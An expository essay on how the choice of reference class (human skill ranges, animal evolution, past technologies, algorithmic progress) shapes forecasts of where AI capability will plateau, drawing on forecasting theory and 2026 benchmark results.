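# How the choice of reference class drives forecasts of where AI capability will plateau

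## What a reference class is and what a plateau forecast must state

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly for more than a decade, and forecasters disagree about where the improvement will level off. Some expect AI to settle near the abilities of the best human experts, some expect it to go far beyond them, and others expect it to stall sooner because money or computing power runs short. Nobody has seen AI reach its limits, so most of these forecasts rely on comparisons, each of which suggests a different plateau. Forecasters look at how widely humans differ in skill, how animal minds compare with ours, where older technologies stopped improving, or how fast AI algorithms have become more efficient.

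A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the one at hand that their outcomes can help forecast it. Forecasting from reference classes developed mainly through work on school curricula and road budgets.

### Forecasting from past cases

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people planning a project tend to underestimate its cost and duration and overestimate its benefits. Experts and laypeople both make this mistake, called the planning fallacy, and knowing about it does not prevent it.

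Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) retells an example from Kahneman's working life. Kahneman was on a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members each wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, and thought the present team slightly weaker than average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

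The expert already had the information for a good forecast but had not used it. The estimate of 18 to 30 months came from the inside view, which means forecasting from the details or mechanism of the case. The estimate of seven to ten years, if ever, came from the outside view, which means forecasting from the statistics of similar cases.

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for large building projects, and the British government adopted it for transport schemes in 2004. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members are comparable. For roads, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used 172 completed projects. The forecaster then finds the distribution of outcomes in that class. In the road class, 40% of projects overran their budgets by 10% or less, and 80% by 32% or less. Finally, the forecaster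 places the new project in the distribution. If planners estimate that a motorway will cost £100 million, they should budget £132 million if they will accept a 20% risk of overrun, or £115 million if they will accept a 50% risk.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, add that 20 to 30 past projects are enough to start with. They also warn against adjusting the result because the new project seems safer than the old ones, since an adjustment without objective evidence reintroduces optimism. Edinburgh's tram cost 52% more than planned in real terms, which is not extreme for its class. Among 63 light rail projects, 6% had overruns of 143% or more.

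The forecast depends heavily on the choice of class. In the British scheme, a guided bus on wheels counts as a road project and a guided bus on tracks counts as rail. At a 50% risk of overrun, a £100 million estimate becomes £115 million in the road class and £140 million in the rail class. The planners have records of many finished projects of both kinds. But Flyvbjerg concedes two limits that matter a good deal for AI: the choice of class gets harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent.

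### One person, several death rates

Life insurance gives a simple example of the difficulty. *Updating the Know Your Chances Website to Include Smoking Status* (Woloshin, Landsman and colleagues, 2023) puts a 60-year-old white American man's chance of dying within ten years at 14.5%. The chance is 9.7% if he has never smoked, 13.2% if he is a former smoker, and 27.3% if he is a current smoker. A current smoker therefore belongs to both the 14.5% class and the 27.3% class, and neither figure is a mistake.

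Life tables divide the population in different ways. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* sorts Americans by age and sex, and gives a man of 60 a 1.13% chance of dying within the year, against 0.69% for a woman. The Society of Actuaries' *2017 Commissioners Standard Ordinary (CSO) Tables*, which life insurers use, also separate smokers from nonsmokers. An insurer could also sort by blood pressure, occupation and the age at which an applicant's parents died. But narrower classes hold fewer people, so the estimates are less certain. Woloshin and colleagues report a margin of error of 14.4% to 14.5% for all white men of 60, and 26.7% to 27.9% for the smokers among them. An insurer who kept narrowing the class would eventually be left with only the applicant, and would have no deaths from which to estimate the risk.

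The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes with different outcome frequencies, and nothing in the data determines which to use. It is obvious that the insurer should take smoking into account only because doctors know, from sources other than the insurer's table, that smoking kills people. Forecasters of AI have no comparable agreement about which features of AI matter.

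The reference class problem is most obvious for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens within a class. But the philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the main rival accounts also face it. These are the classical account, which counts equally possible cases; the logical account, which measures how strongly evidence supports a claim; the propensity account, which treats probability as a physical tendency; and the subjectivist account, which treats it as a person's degree of belief. Even someone who calls a 30% chance of an AI plateau "just my opinion" had to think of AI as one kind of thing or another to arrive at 30% and not 70%.

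Insurers cope because they make thousands of predictions, and their errors can average out. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* makes a related argument that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many simultaneous predictions but cannot solve it for any individual one. The future of AI is an individual case, and it lacks anything like 172 finished roads. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, reserves "reference class" for large samples of closely similar cases and calls anything looser an analogy. Several of the comparisons people make with AI are analogies by that standard, though writers often call them reference classes. Critics complain of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one that favours its own conclusion.

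### Height, date, duration and cause

To choose the right comparison, it helps to know whether the forecast is about a ceiling, a plateau or takeoff, which are easy to confuse. A ceiling is the highest level a capability can reach under stated limits, such as fixed hardware or the laws of physics. A plateau is a long period of little progress, which may occur well below the ceiling and may end. Takeoff is the progress from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level, and forecasters describe it by its speed and extent.

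*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, gives the purest example of a ceiling. This is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that gets the best possible average result over all computable tasks. No computer can run AIXI, and real systems can only approach it from below. Knowing that this ceiling exists doesn't help to judge whether progress will stall in 2028. The speed of takeoff is also separate from where progress ends, since a slow takeoff that lasts decades could end much higher than a very fast one that soon stops.

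A complete plateau forecast has four parts: the capability level at which progress stalls, when the stall begins, how long it lasts, and what limit causes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes one, the "Progress stalls" scenario from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In this scenario, AI stalls at a level where it quickly does tasks that take humans hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help. The stall begins after 2025 and lasts until at least 2030. Possible causes include diminishing returns from larger training runs, limited access to computing power, a drop in investment and a lack of algorithmic breakthroughs. The OECD judged this scenario plausible, along with three in which progress continues.

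Because the scenario spells all this out, it can be checked, and by mid-2026 there was already evidence against it. Genewein and colleagues list AI work that includes a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks. Such work would take a human far more than a few hours, and it came after the supposed halt. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that AI has so far passed every predicted plateau, though one could still come. A forecaster who named a level of capability that AI has since passed was wrong, whereas one who named only a date may have been early.

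Two forecasters can also agree on one part of a forecast and differ on another without noticing. Both might expect AI to level off in 2030 at the standard of the best human scientists, one because AI learns from work that humans have produced, the other because investors will lose patience. Their forecasts match for 2030 but differ afterwards, because a shortage of money ends when the money returns or chips get cheaper, whereas a dependence on human examples lasts until somebody finds another way to train AI. How long a plateau lasts depends on its cause, so a forecast that leaves out the cause gives no good reason to expect the plateau to last.

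Another example is a pair of statements by Genewein and colleagues that seem to conflict but could both be true. They think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least when one considers AI systems working together. They also say that progress under current methods might reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. These are compatible because the first statement is about the capability level of a plateau and gives no date, and the second covers only current methods and doesn't specify the level at which their progress would end.

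A plateau forecast must also state what is expected to level off. A plateau in what AI can do would not necessarily mean a plateau in its effects on the economy. Even if capability stopped improving today, the use of AI could keep growing, because the price of a given capability falls every year. Genewein and colleagues work through a case in which the computing cost of a fixed task drops fourfold each year. A job that costs $1 billion now would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

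### Capability has no natural unit

Height is the hardest of the four parts to state because it needs a scale. The inputs to AI are fairly easy to measure. Forecasters often use effective compute, which is the computation that goes into developing AI multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies effective compute by about 1.5 a year, growing investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. The combined factor is about 11, which they round down to 10, so effective compute grows by roughly one order of magnitude (OOM) a year. Ten years at that pace would multiply it by ten billion. The factor for algorithms is uncertain, and some estimates put it at 6, which would double the yearly total.

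How fast capability grows also depends on how it scales with compute. Increasing compute tenfold each year produces steady progress if each equal step in capability requires ten times as much compute as the last, but exponential growth if capability is proportional to compute. Genewein and colleagues do not think anyone can say for certain which it will be, and part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an "equal step" in capability.

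Test scores can't show where AI capability will plateau, because no one can score above 100% and so every test eventually produces a plateau of its own. A popular alternative is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes half the time. It has no upper limit, but the shape of its growth depends on the scale used to plot it. If the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, the curve gets steeper and steeper on a graph in hours but is a straight line on a graph that counts doublings.

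Forecasters can also disagree about the shape of the curve. An S-curve starts out exponential, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. Its early part looks almost exactly like exponential growth that never levels off. The evaluation group METR read its time-horizon data as exponential, while *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to the same data, with a midpoint in June 2025.

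The most ambitious attempt at a neutral scale is the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. Genewein and colleagues use the score only for orientation and base their threshold for superintelligence on human performance. Because people can do more with better tools and textbooks, they tie the threshold to a fixed date. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. This definition is sensible, but other researchers could reasonably have chosen a different one.

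The choice of scale is therefore part of the comparison, and it strongly affects where a plateau seems plausible. On a school exam, the gap between a weak pupil and the best one fills most of the scale, so a plateau near the top looks natural. If the scale instead runs from insects through humans to the limits of physics, all of humanity may occupy a short stretch of it, and a plateau within that stretch would look like a coincidence.

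Four comparisons dominate the debate. The first is the human range, which runs from a novice or low-performing adult to the best human at a task. The best human's level might be a limit for AI or just a point it passes. The second is animal cognition, which covers a longer scale. The differences between species, and how they evolved, offer clues about how much room there is above humans. The third is past technologies, which include cases where rapid improvement slowed and show why it did. The fourth is algorithmic progress, the record of efficiency gains in AI itself, which suggests how much more AI could get out of a fixed stock of hardware before those gains run out. The human and animal comparisons are mostly useful for forecasting the height of a plateau. Forecasters have to rely more on past technologies and algorithmic progress to predict its date, duration and cause.

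## The best humans as a ceiling, or as a point AI passes

Comparing AI with the human range leads to two opposite forecasts. One is that AI will improve through the range and slow down near the top, either because it learns from people or because the best people are already close to the limit of what the task allows. The other is that the best human is one point on a much longer scale, and AI will pass it without slowing. If the human range is narrow, AI will go quickly from doing a job badly to doing it better than anyone.

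### Why AI might level off near the best humans

AI progress might plateau near the level of the best humans because copying is easier than discovering. Many twelve-year-olds can learn calculus, but nobody invented it until the seventeenth century. A language model starts out by learning to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, so it can pick up what people already know fairly easily. After that, it has to learn from the world through experiments and trial and error, which is slow for people and may be slow for AI. AI could still surpass the best humans, but each further gain would take much more effort than the ones before.

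Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, disputed this in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a model has to work out the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind people's writing to predict it well. A model that understands ordinary people this well, he said, could also work out what someone wiser and more capable than any of them would do, even if no such person exists.

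Defenders of the soft cap reply that human text is good training material because people have already examined the world and condensed their findings into words. If models could learn as much from any other recording of the world, developers wouldn't go to such lengths to obtain text. But text leaves out whatever people have never noticed, and extrapolation can fill only some of the gaps. Running a thousand copies of a model that imitates a brilliant researcher would help, but the copies cost money and may all have to wait for the same experiments.

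If this argument is right, AI progress should slow least where AI can get quick feedback from something other than people, as in games, where the rules determine who won, and mathematics, where a program can check a proof line by line. It should slow most where feedback comes from long experiments or human opinion.

On some tasks, AI may have little room to outperform skilled people, however it learns. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess, where people calculate badly and computers can do much better. An election result depends partly on events that nobody can foresee, so even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong, and the best human forecasters may already be close to that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting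 geopolitical events, especially teams of people with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, presumably because the targets have good reasons to resist.

No new training method would lift a limit of this kind. But the argument requires skilled humans to be near the limit, and the difficulty of predicting something doesn't mean they are. The weather is chaotic, but computers forecast it far better than unaided people do. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the predictions about both forecasting and persuasion.

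Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. AI can hardly come out ahead in that comparison, since the people can use the same AI. This is different from claiming that AI itself will plateau. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they deny predicting that progress will stop, and they say many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, where better technical design can't remove them.

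The last argument for a plateau is that humans' large lead over other animals may not predict a similar AI lead over humans. *How Smart Are Humans?*, an essay its author labels "free speculation", attributes much of the human lead to language, which lets people exchange complex ideas and build up knowledge over generations. If a human is only about one and a half times as intelligent as another primate, and language explains the rest of the lead, orangutans with language might eventually outcompete humans without it. And if language was a one-off gain, AI may have no similar gain ahead of it, which would leave the world with "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

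The evidence that sharing knowledge made humans powerful is thin. Children who grew up without language would be the natural test, but the best-known case, a girl called Genie, also suffered severe abuse and isolation. A stronger objection is that if sharing knowledge did make humans powerful, AI should benefit even more, because engineers can copy a trained model exactly, whereas a teacher may spend years on a student without passing on everything they know. One commenter adds that a genius running 10,000 times faster on 10,000 processors would effectively be a god. The author accepts that such systems would have enormous advantages, but thinks their growth would depend on memory, data and processor time, which people could ration. The author's argument therefore concerns the intelligence of a single AI and has little bearing on what many could do together.

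### Yudkowsky's scale and the width of the human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, thinks the human range of intelligence looks wide only because people spend their lives comparing themselves with one another. His essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences, describes the everyday scale of intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. His own scale starts with a mouse and then a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost together, and continues far beyond them. He places the two so close because all human brains have the same parts and at most minor genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs much more. He also thinks evolution fitted the brain for hunting and for arguing over the meat, so even Einstein's brain was poorly suited to physics.

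The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein "should be way off on the right". His objection concerns the spacing between humans, which is a separate question from how far ability can extend beyond them. A forecaster could believe both that people differ enormously and that AI will go far beyond all of them. But if people are close in ability, AI that matches a slow adult should outperform everybody soon afterwards.

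*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for AI forecasts, disputes only the spacing, giving several signs that the range of human ability is large compared with the range below it. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100, even though the entrants had all chosen the field and were probably above average at it. For most tasks, there are also some people who cannot do them at all.

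Other measurements make the range of human ability look narrow. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities that have a natural unit of measurement, including running. The best were often only two or three times as good as the worst.

How far the best humans are from other minds depends on how one measures distance. A 1960s experiment compared how many trials different species needed to learn the oddity problem, which is to pick the odd one out of a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. Counted in trials, the children were nearly as far from the best humans as from the monkeys. But measured as a ratio, the gap between the children and the best humans was much larger, because the best humans learned five and a half times as fast as the children, who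 learned only about twice as fast as the monkeys. As Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026), capability has no scale with equal steps, so it isn't clear what it means for two minds to be "close together".

Even if everyone agreed on a scale, the similarity of human brains would not imply fast AI progress. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. The slow cars are slow because something in them is broken, such as a fuel tank. Fixing the tank takes only an afternoon, because nearly all the design work for a fast car is already there. Someone building a car from scratch has no such design, so matching the slowest car in the yard does not mean they will soon match the fastest.

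People may differ in intelligence for a similar reason. Harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so human intelligence would vary whether or not a better brain is hard to design. Grace points out that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet AI reached the level of the dead long ago and did not then quickly surpass living people.

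A commenter asked whether computers might quickly become better versions of the same design. Grace replied that the leading AI is by definition the best that anyone has built, so developers are unlikely to have a good design that they have only built in faulty versions. That reply looks weaker now than it did in 2015, because much of the progress in language models has come from training similar designs with more data and computing power. Earlier models fell well short of what their designs could achieve.

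Grace's argument applies in both directions, as AI Impacts recognises. The similarity of human brains doesn't show that AI will cross the human range quickly, nor does the variation in human performance show that it will cross slowly. The time AI has taken to cross the range on past tasks is a better guide.

### How long machines took to cross the range

AI Impacts looked for the year a machine first performed like a human beginner and the year one first outperformed the best human. The crossing time is the number of years between the two.

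| Task | Reached beginner or amateur level | Passed top human level | Crossing time | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 at the latest | 2006 | About 49 years | Kept improving at a similar pace |
| Checkers | 1952 | 1994 | About 40 years | Solved in 2007 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years | Much stronger within months |
| ImageNet (naming pictures) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | Improved more slowly |

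The dates when chess programs entered and passed the human range are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores. A beginner has about 800, and the highest human rating on record is 2,882. The start date is 1957, when a program had a rating of 800 according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source. The end date is better documented. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but a player can win a match without being the stronger player overall, so AI Impacts uses 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2,902.

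Early Go programs did not play in tournaments, so we can only make informed guesses about their strength in the 1980s. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, infers when AI passed the best human players from two results. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. In October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Unless Ke Jie could have won about 89% of games against the May version, the October version was the better player.

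ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and a contestant gets five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner's level by testing five people, drawn from its own staff and their friends. They were right between 74% and 89% of the time, with a median of 81%. The upper level came from the better of two annotators who had studied the categories, who was right 94.9% of the time. In 2012 the program AlexNet reached about 85%, which beat the median beginner but not the best of the five, and in 2015 a program reached 95.5%. Nobody trains for years to name ImageNet pictures, so the range that programs crossed in those three years is narrower than the range from a chess beginner to Kasparov.

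None of these programs stalled at the level of the best humans. The best chess program was rated 3,558 in July 2020, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006, compared with about 43 a year between 1957 and 2006. Chess programs mostly play each other, so their ratings aren't strictly comparable with human ones, but nothing suggests that the human champion's level was a barrier. Checkers did have a ceiling, but it was perfect play, which researchers worked out in 2007, rather than human skill. Progress on ImageNet did slow down, but with an error rate of 4.5%, there was little room left for improvement.

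These crossings support neither a human-level ceiling nor Yudkowsky's view that AI would cross the human range quickly. In board games, machines took decades to cross that range and then kept improving. AI Impacts warns that its best-documented cases are mostly board games. Progress on ImageNet suggests that the crossing may be faster in other tasks.

Counting in years may also mislead, because the inputs to AI now grow much faster. If computers had improved by a factor of 1.5 a year throughout the chess crossing, they would have improved by between eight and nine orders of magnitude over the 49 years. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute for AI would increase by the same amount in less than nine years. This is only an illustration, since chess programs also got better algorithms and AI investment may not keep growing. A single program can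 make the crossing even faster once researchers know how to build it. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself chess and Go from the rules alone and passed the best humans within hours or days.

### Mathematics and research in 2026

AI has now solved problems that the best humans had failed to solve for decades. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was proved with AI. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the most important result in the field so far that year. In early December, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which concerns operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, and an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

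No human had written down these proofs, so the models could not have copied them. That refutes any strict version of the claim that AI trained on human work can't exceed it. In September, Gebru and Bender argued in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion piece for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, that the summer's AI results in mathematics were less novel than they looked. This is much harder to maintain about the later results. Even if the models only combined existing techniques, mathematicians knew those techniques too and had plenty of time to combine them. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees, a problem also open for decades, and credited its main ideas entirely to AI.

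A weaker form of the soft cap is still plausible. A program can check a proof without human opinion, so mathematics is one of the areas where the argument from training data predicts the least slowing. The proofs show that AI can discover things when checking is quick. They are much weaker evidence about medicine or politics, where one test of an idea can take years.

Software is also fairly easy to check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) compared public models with skilled people for METR and found that the models usually matched or beat them on coding and optimisation tasks. But these people were not the best in the world. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires to time its tasks are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended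 leading universities. AI that outperforms such people may still fall short of the best engineers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to scientific judgment by giving models and human experts eight unpublished problems from AI research, such as how to choose the training data for a language model. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill had little effect on the result. Each attempt got 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best of their attempts became the human standard.

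The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours on the chip to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. GPT-4 (2023) had a multiplier of 0.03, and o1 (late 2024) had 0.07. The best model in 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differ greatly between the eight tasks.

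Language models went from less than a tenth of the expert's efficiency to more than double it in about two years. Most of that gain came after December 2025, when the doubling time for their efficiency relative to the expert fell from 14 months to three. At the faster pace, models would go from a tenth of the expert's efficiency to parity in about ten months. That is much closer to the ImageNet crossing than to the one in chess, but the ten months cover only the approach to expert level, because Jaffe and Sherburn tested no beginners.

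AI has progressed at a similar speed on software tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the time horizon at 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, from 2022, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, from early 2026. These figures don't give a date for AI passing the best humans either, because an AI that can complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily match more skilled people.

TasteVal is good evidence against a ceiling at the level of a strong researcher, but the best of a few experts on one problem may be well below the best person alive. The experts also could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, so the result doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with people who use AI. The models gained more in efficiency than in the quality of their final answers. Their final scores relative to the expert's doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

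Experts still did some things better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model classify 540 AI submissions according to whether each one tuned a known recipe, combined known parts, modified a part or invented a new one. It found no inventions, and none in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The experts invented nothing either: 20% of their submissions tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a part. The absence of AI inventions therefore doesn't by itself show that AI can copy but not discover. Inventing something may be a poor strategy with 40 hours of computing time, in which case the test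 can't show whether AI is worse at it than people.

In one part of TasteVal, models had to predict the score of an experiment before it ran. Chance limits how accurate these predictions can be, which is the kind of ceiling Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. To estimate that limit, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each. On their scale, guessing that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.61, and even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of that gap and, on the current trend, would close 90% of it by 2030. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test how well people predict the same experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on that comparison, which the same method could provide for other forecasting tasks.

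### Tasks whose answers are hard to check

When a computer can check the answer, developers can let a model make a huge number of attempts and reward the successful ones. This method, reinforcement learning, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. It works less well when nobody can say quickly whether an attempt succeeded, as with the choice of a new research direction. A human-level plateau is most plausible on such tasks, and AI is still below human level on several of them.

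Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in its November tests, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier models were clearly below it.

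*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was just over a third of the way from chance to human level.

Models also have trouble coming up with their own research proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that human researchers later published. The AI proposals reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in those papers. This result alone proves little, since a brilliant idea that no human had would also fail to match. But experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated them below the human papers, and gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. The models had apparently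 not found good directions that people had overlooked. This is the best support in the 2026 evidence for the view that AI does worse when it departs from existing human work.

A model's success on checkable tasks is some evidence of its judgment elsewhere. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices that arise partway through long tasks, where it becomes clear only later which option was better. Across 11 models, the results correlated at 0.63 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, so coding scores explain about 39% of the variance in this kind of judgment. The four best coding models were within 4 points of each other on coding but nearly 11 points apart on judgment. Letting models reason for longer did not help, perhaps because the information they needed did not exist yet.

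In a more direct test, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of their tasks, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The newer model was about eight times as efficient as the older one with the score visible and about nine times with it hidden, so the improvement between them seems to have carried over almost entirely. The comparison with human experts also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores. But the tasks still had an exact score, and moving to tasks where success is a matter of opinion would be a bigger step.

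Ordinary work inside AI companies is messier than any of these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real use with estimates based on METR's benchmark. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. A forecaster who treated the benchmark results as AI's general level would therefore greatly overestimate it. The real-world figure is still rising, so this is not a plateau, but AI can evidently be far ahead of skilled humans on one kind of task and well behind them on another that looks similar.

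When people judge a task, it may be hard to tell whether an AI has passed human level. On TASTE, a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them and was right. Its score could level off near the human figure while its judgment kept improving. The only way to find out whether it had better judgment would be to carry out the proposals and see which worked, which can take years for a research programme.

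## Animal brains and evolution as a guide to the room above humans

Contests with people can show that AI has passed the best of them, but not how much better it could become. Some forecasters estimate that from how far humans are ahead of other animals. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago and have similar brains, yet humans have landed on the Moon while chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks. If a modest change in the brain produced such a large gain in ability, another modest change might produce another large gain, and AI developers might find that change quickly.

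### Did better brains get harder to evolve?

The most detailed version of this argument is Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Yudkowsky asks whether each improvement in the brains of humans and their extinct relatives was harder to achieve than the one before. The step from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from there to modern humans took about 1.8 million. If improvements had become much harder, we would expect the later step to have taken longer. Yudkowsky concedes that these species are arbitrary markers and that nobody can measure the improvement between them, but he thinks that brain sizes, tools and campfires are all evidence of steady or accelerating progress.

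The growth of the brain is further evidence. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favor using the saved energy elsewhere, perhaps on the immune system, and brains would shrink. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so improvements in brain design must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total.

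One objection is that hominids increasingly competed by using their brains, so natural selection for better brains may have become much stronger in later periods. Brains could then have improved steadily even as further improvement became harder. Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. If a mutation raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. A mutation with a hundredth of that advantage has a 0.06% chance and takes 87,500 generations, or about two million years. If improvements to the brain had become that much less valuable, human evolution would have almost stopped.

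This shows that better brains kept helping hominids to have children, but not necessarily that hominids kept getting much better at thinking. Someone only slightly cleverer than their neighbours might have had many more children, particularly if people preferred clever partners. Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken the argument, because an AI working on a scientific problem gets no such bonus for being slightly better than its rivals.

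Yudkowsky extends the argument from hominids to AI by adding that natural selection improved brains from outside at a roughly constant rate, whereas an AI that improves itself gets better at making the next improvement. He expects such an AI either to get stuck or to improve extremely fast, with little in between. He also sees no reason why progress should suddenly become harder just above the human level. He therefore forecasts a high plateau and a fast climb, but gives no date for either. By late 2026, AI was choosing AI experiments more efficiently than the experts in the TasteVal study, and progress had sped up over months without runaway acceleration. That looks like the middle ground Yudkowsky thought would be narrow, though he could reply that AI is still passing through it.

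### What natural selection rewarded

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the rapid rise in ability from apes to humans is a poor guide to AI. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he points out that natural selection hardly favored chimpanzees that were better at making technology, doing science or building up a culture. Even among early humans, passing on knowledge helped the group a great deal but the individual only a little. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at these things could therefore go unused for millions of years. When circumstances changed and selection began to favor these skills, ability rose quickly. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements along the way and make smoother progress. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI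 Takeoff Speeds*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander.

Christiano's reply is about how fast AI capability will rise, and it doesn't lower the estimate of where it will plateau. It may even raise that estimate, because if human brains have had little time to adapt to science, they are probably far from the best possible brains for it.

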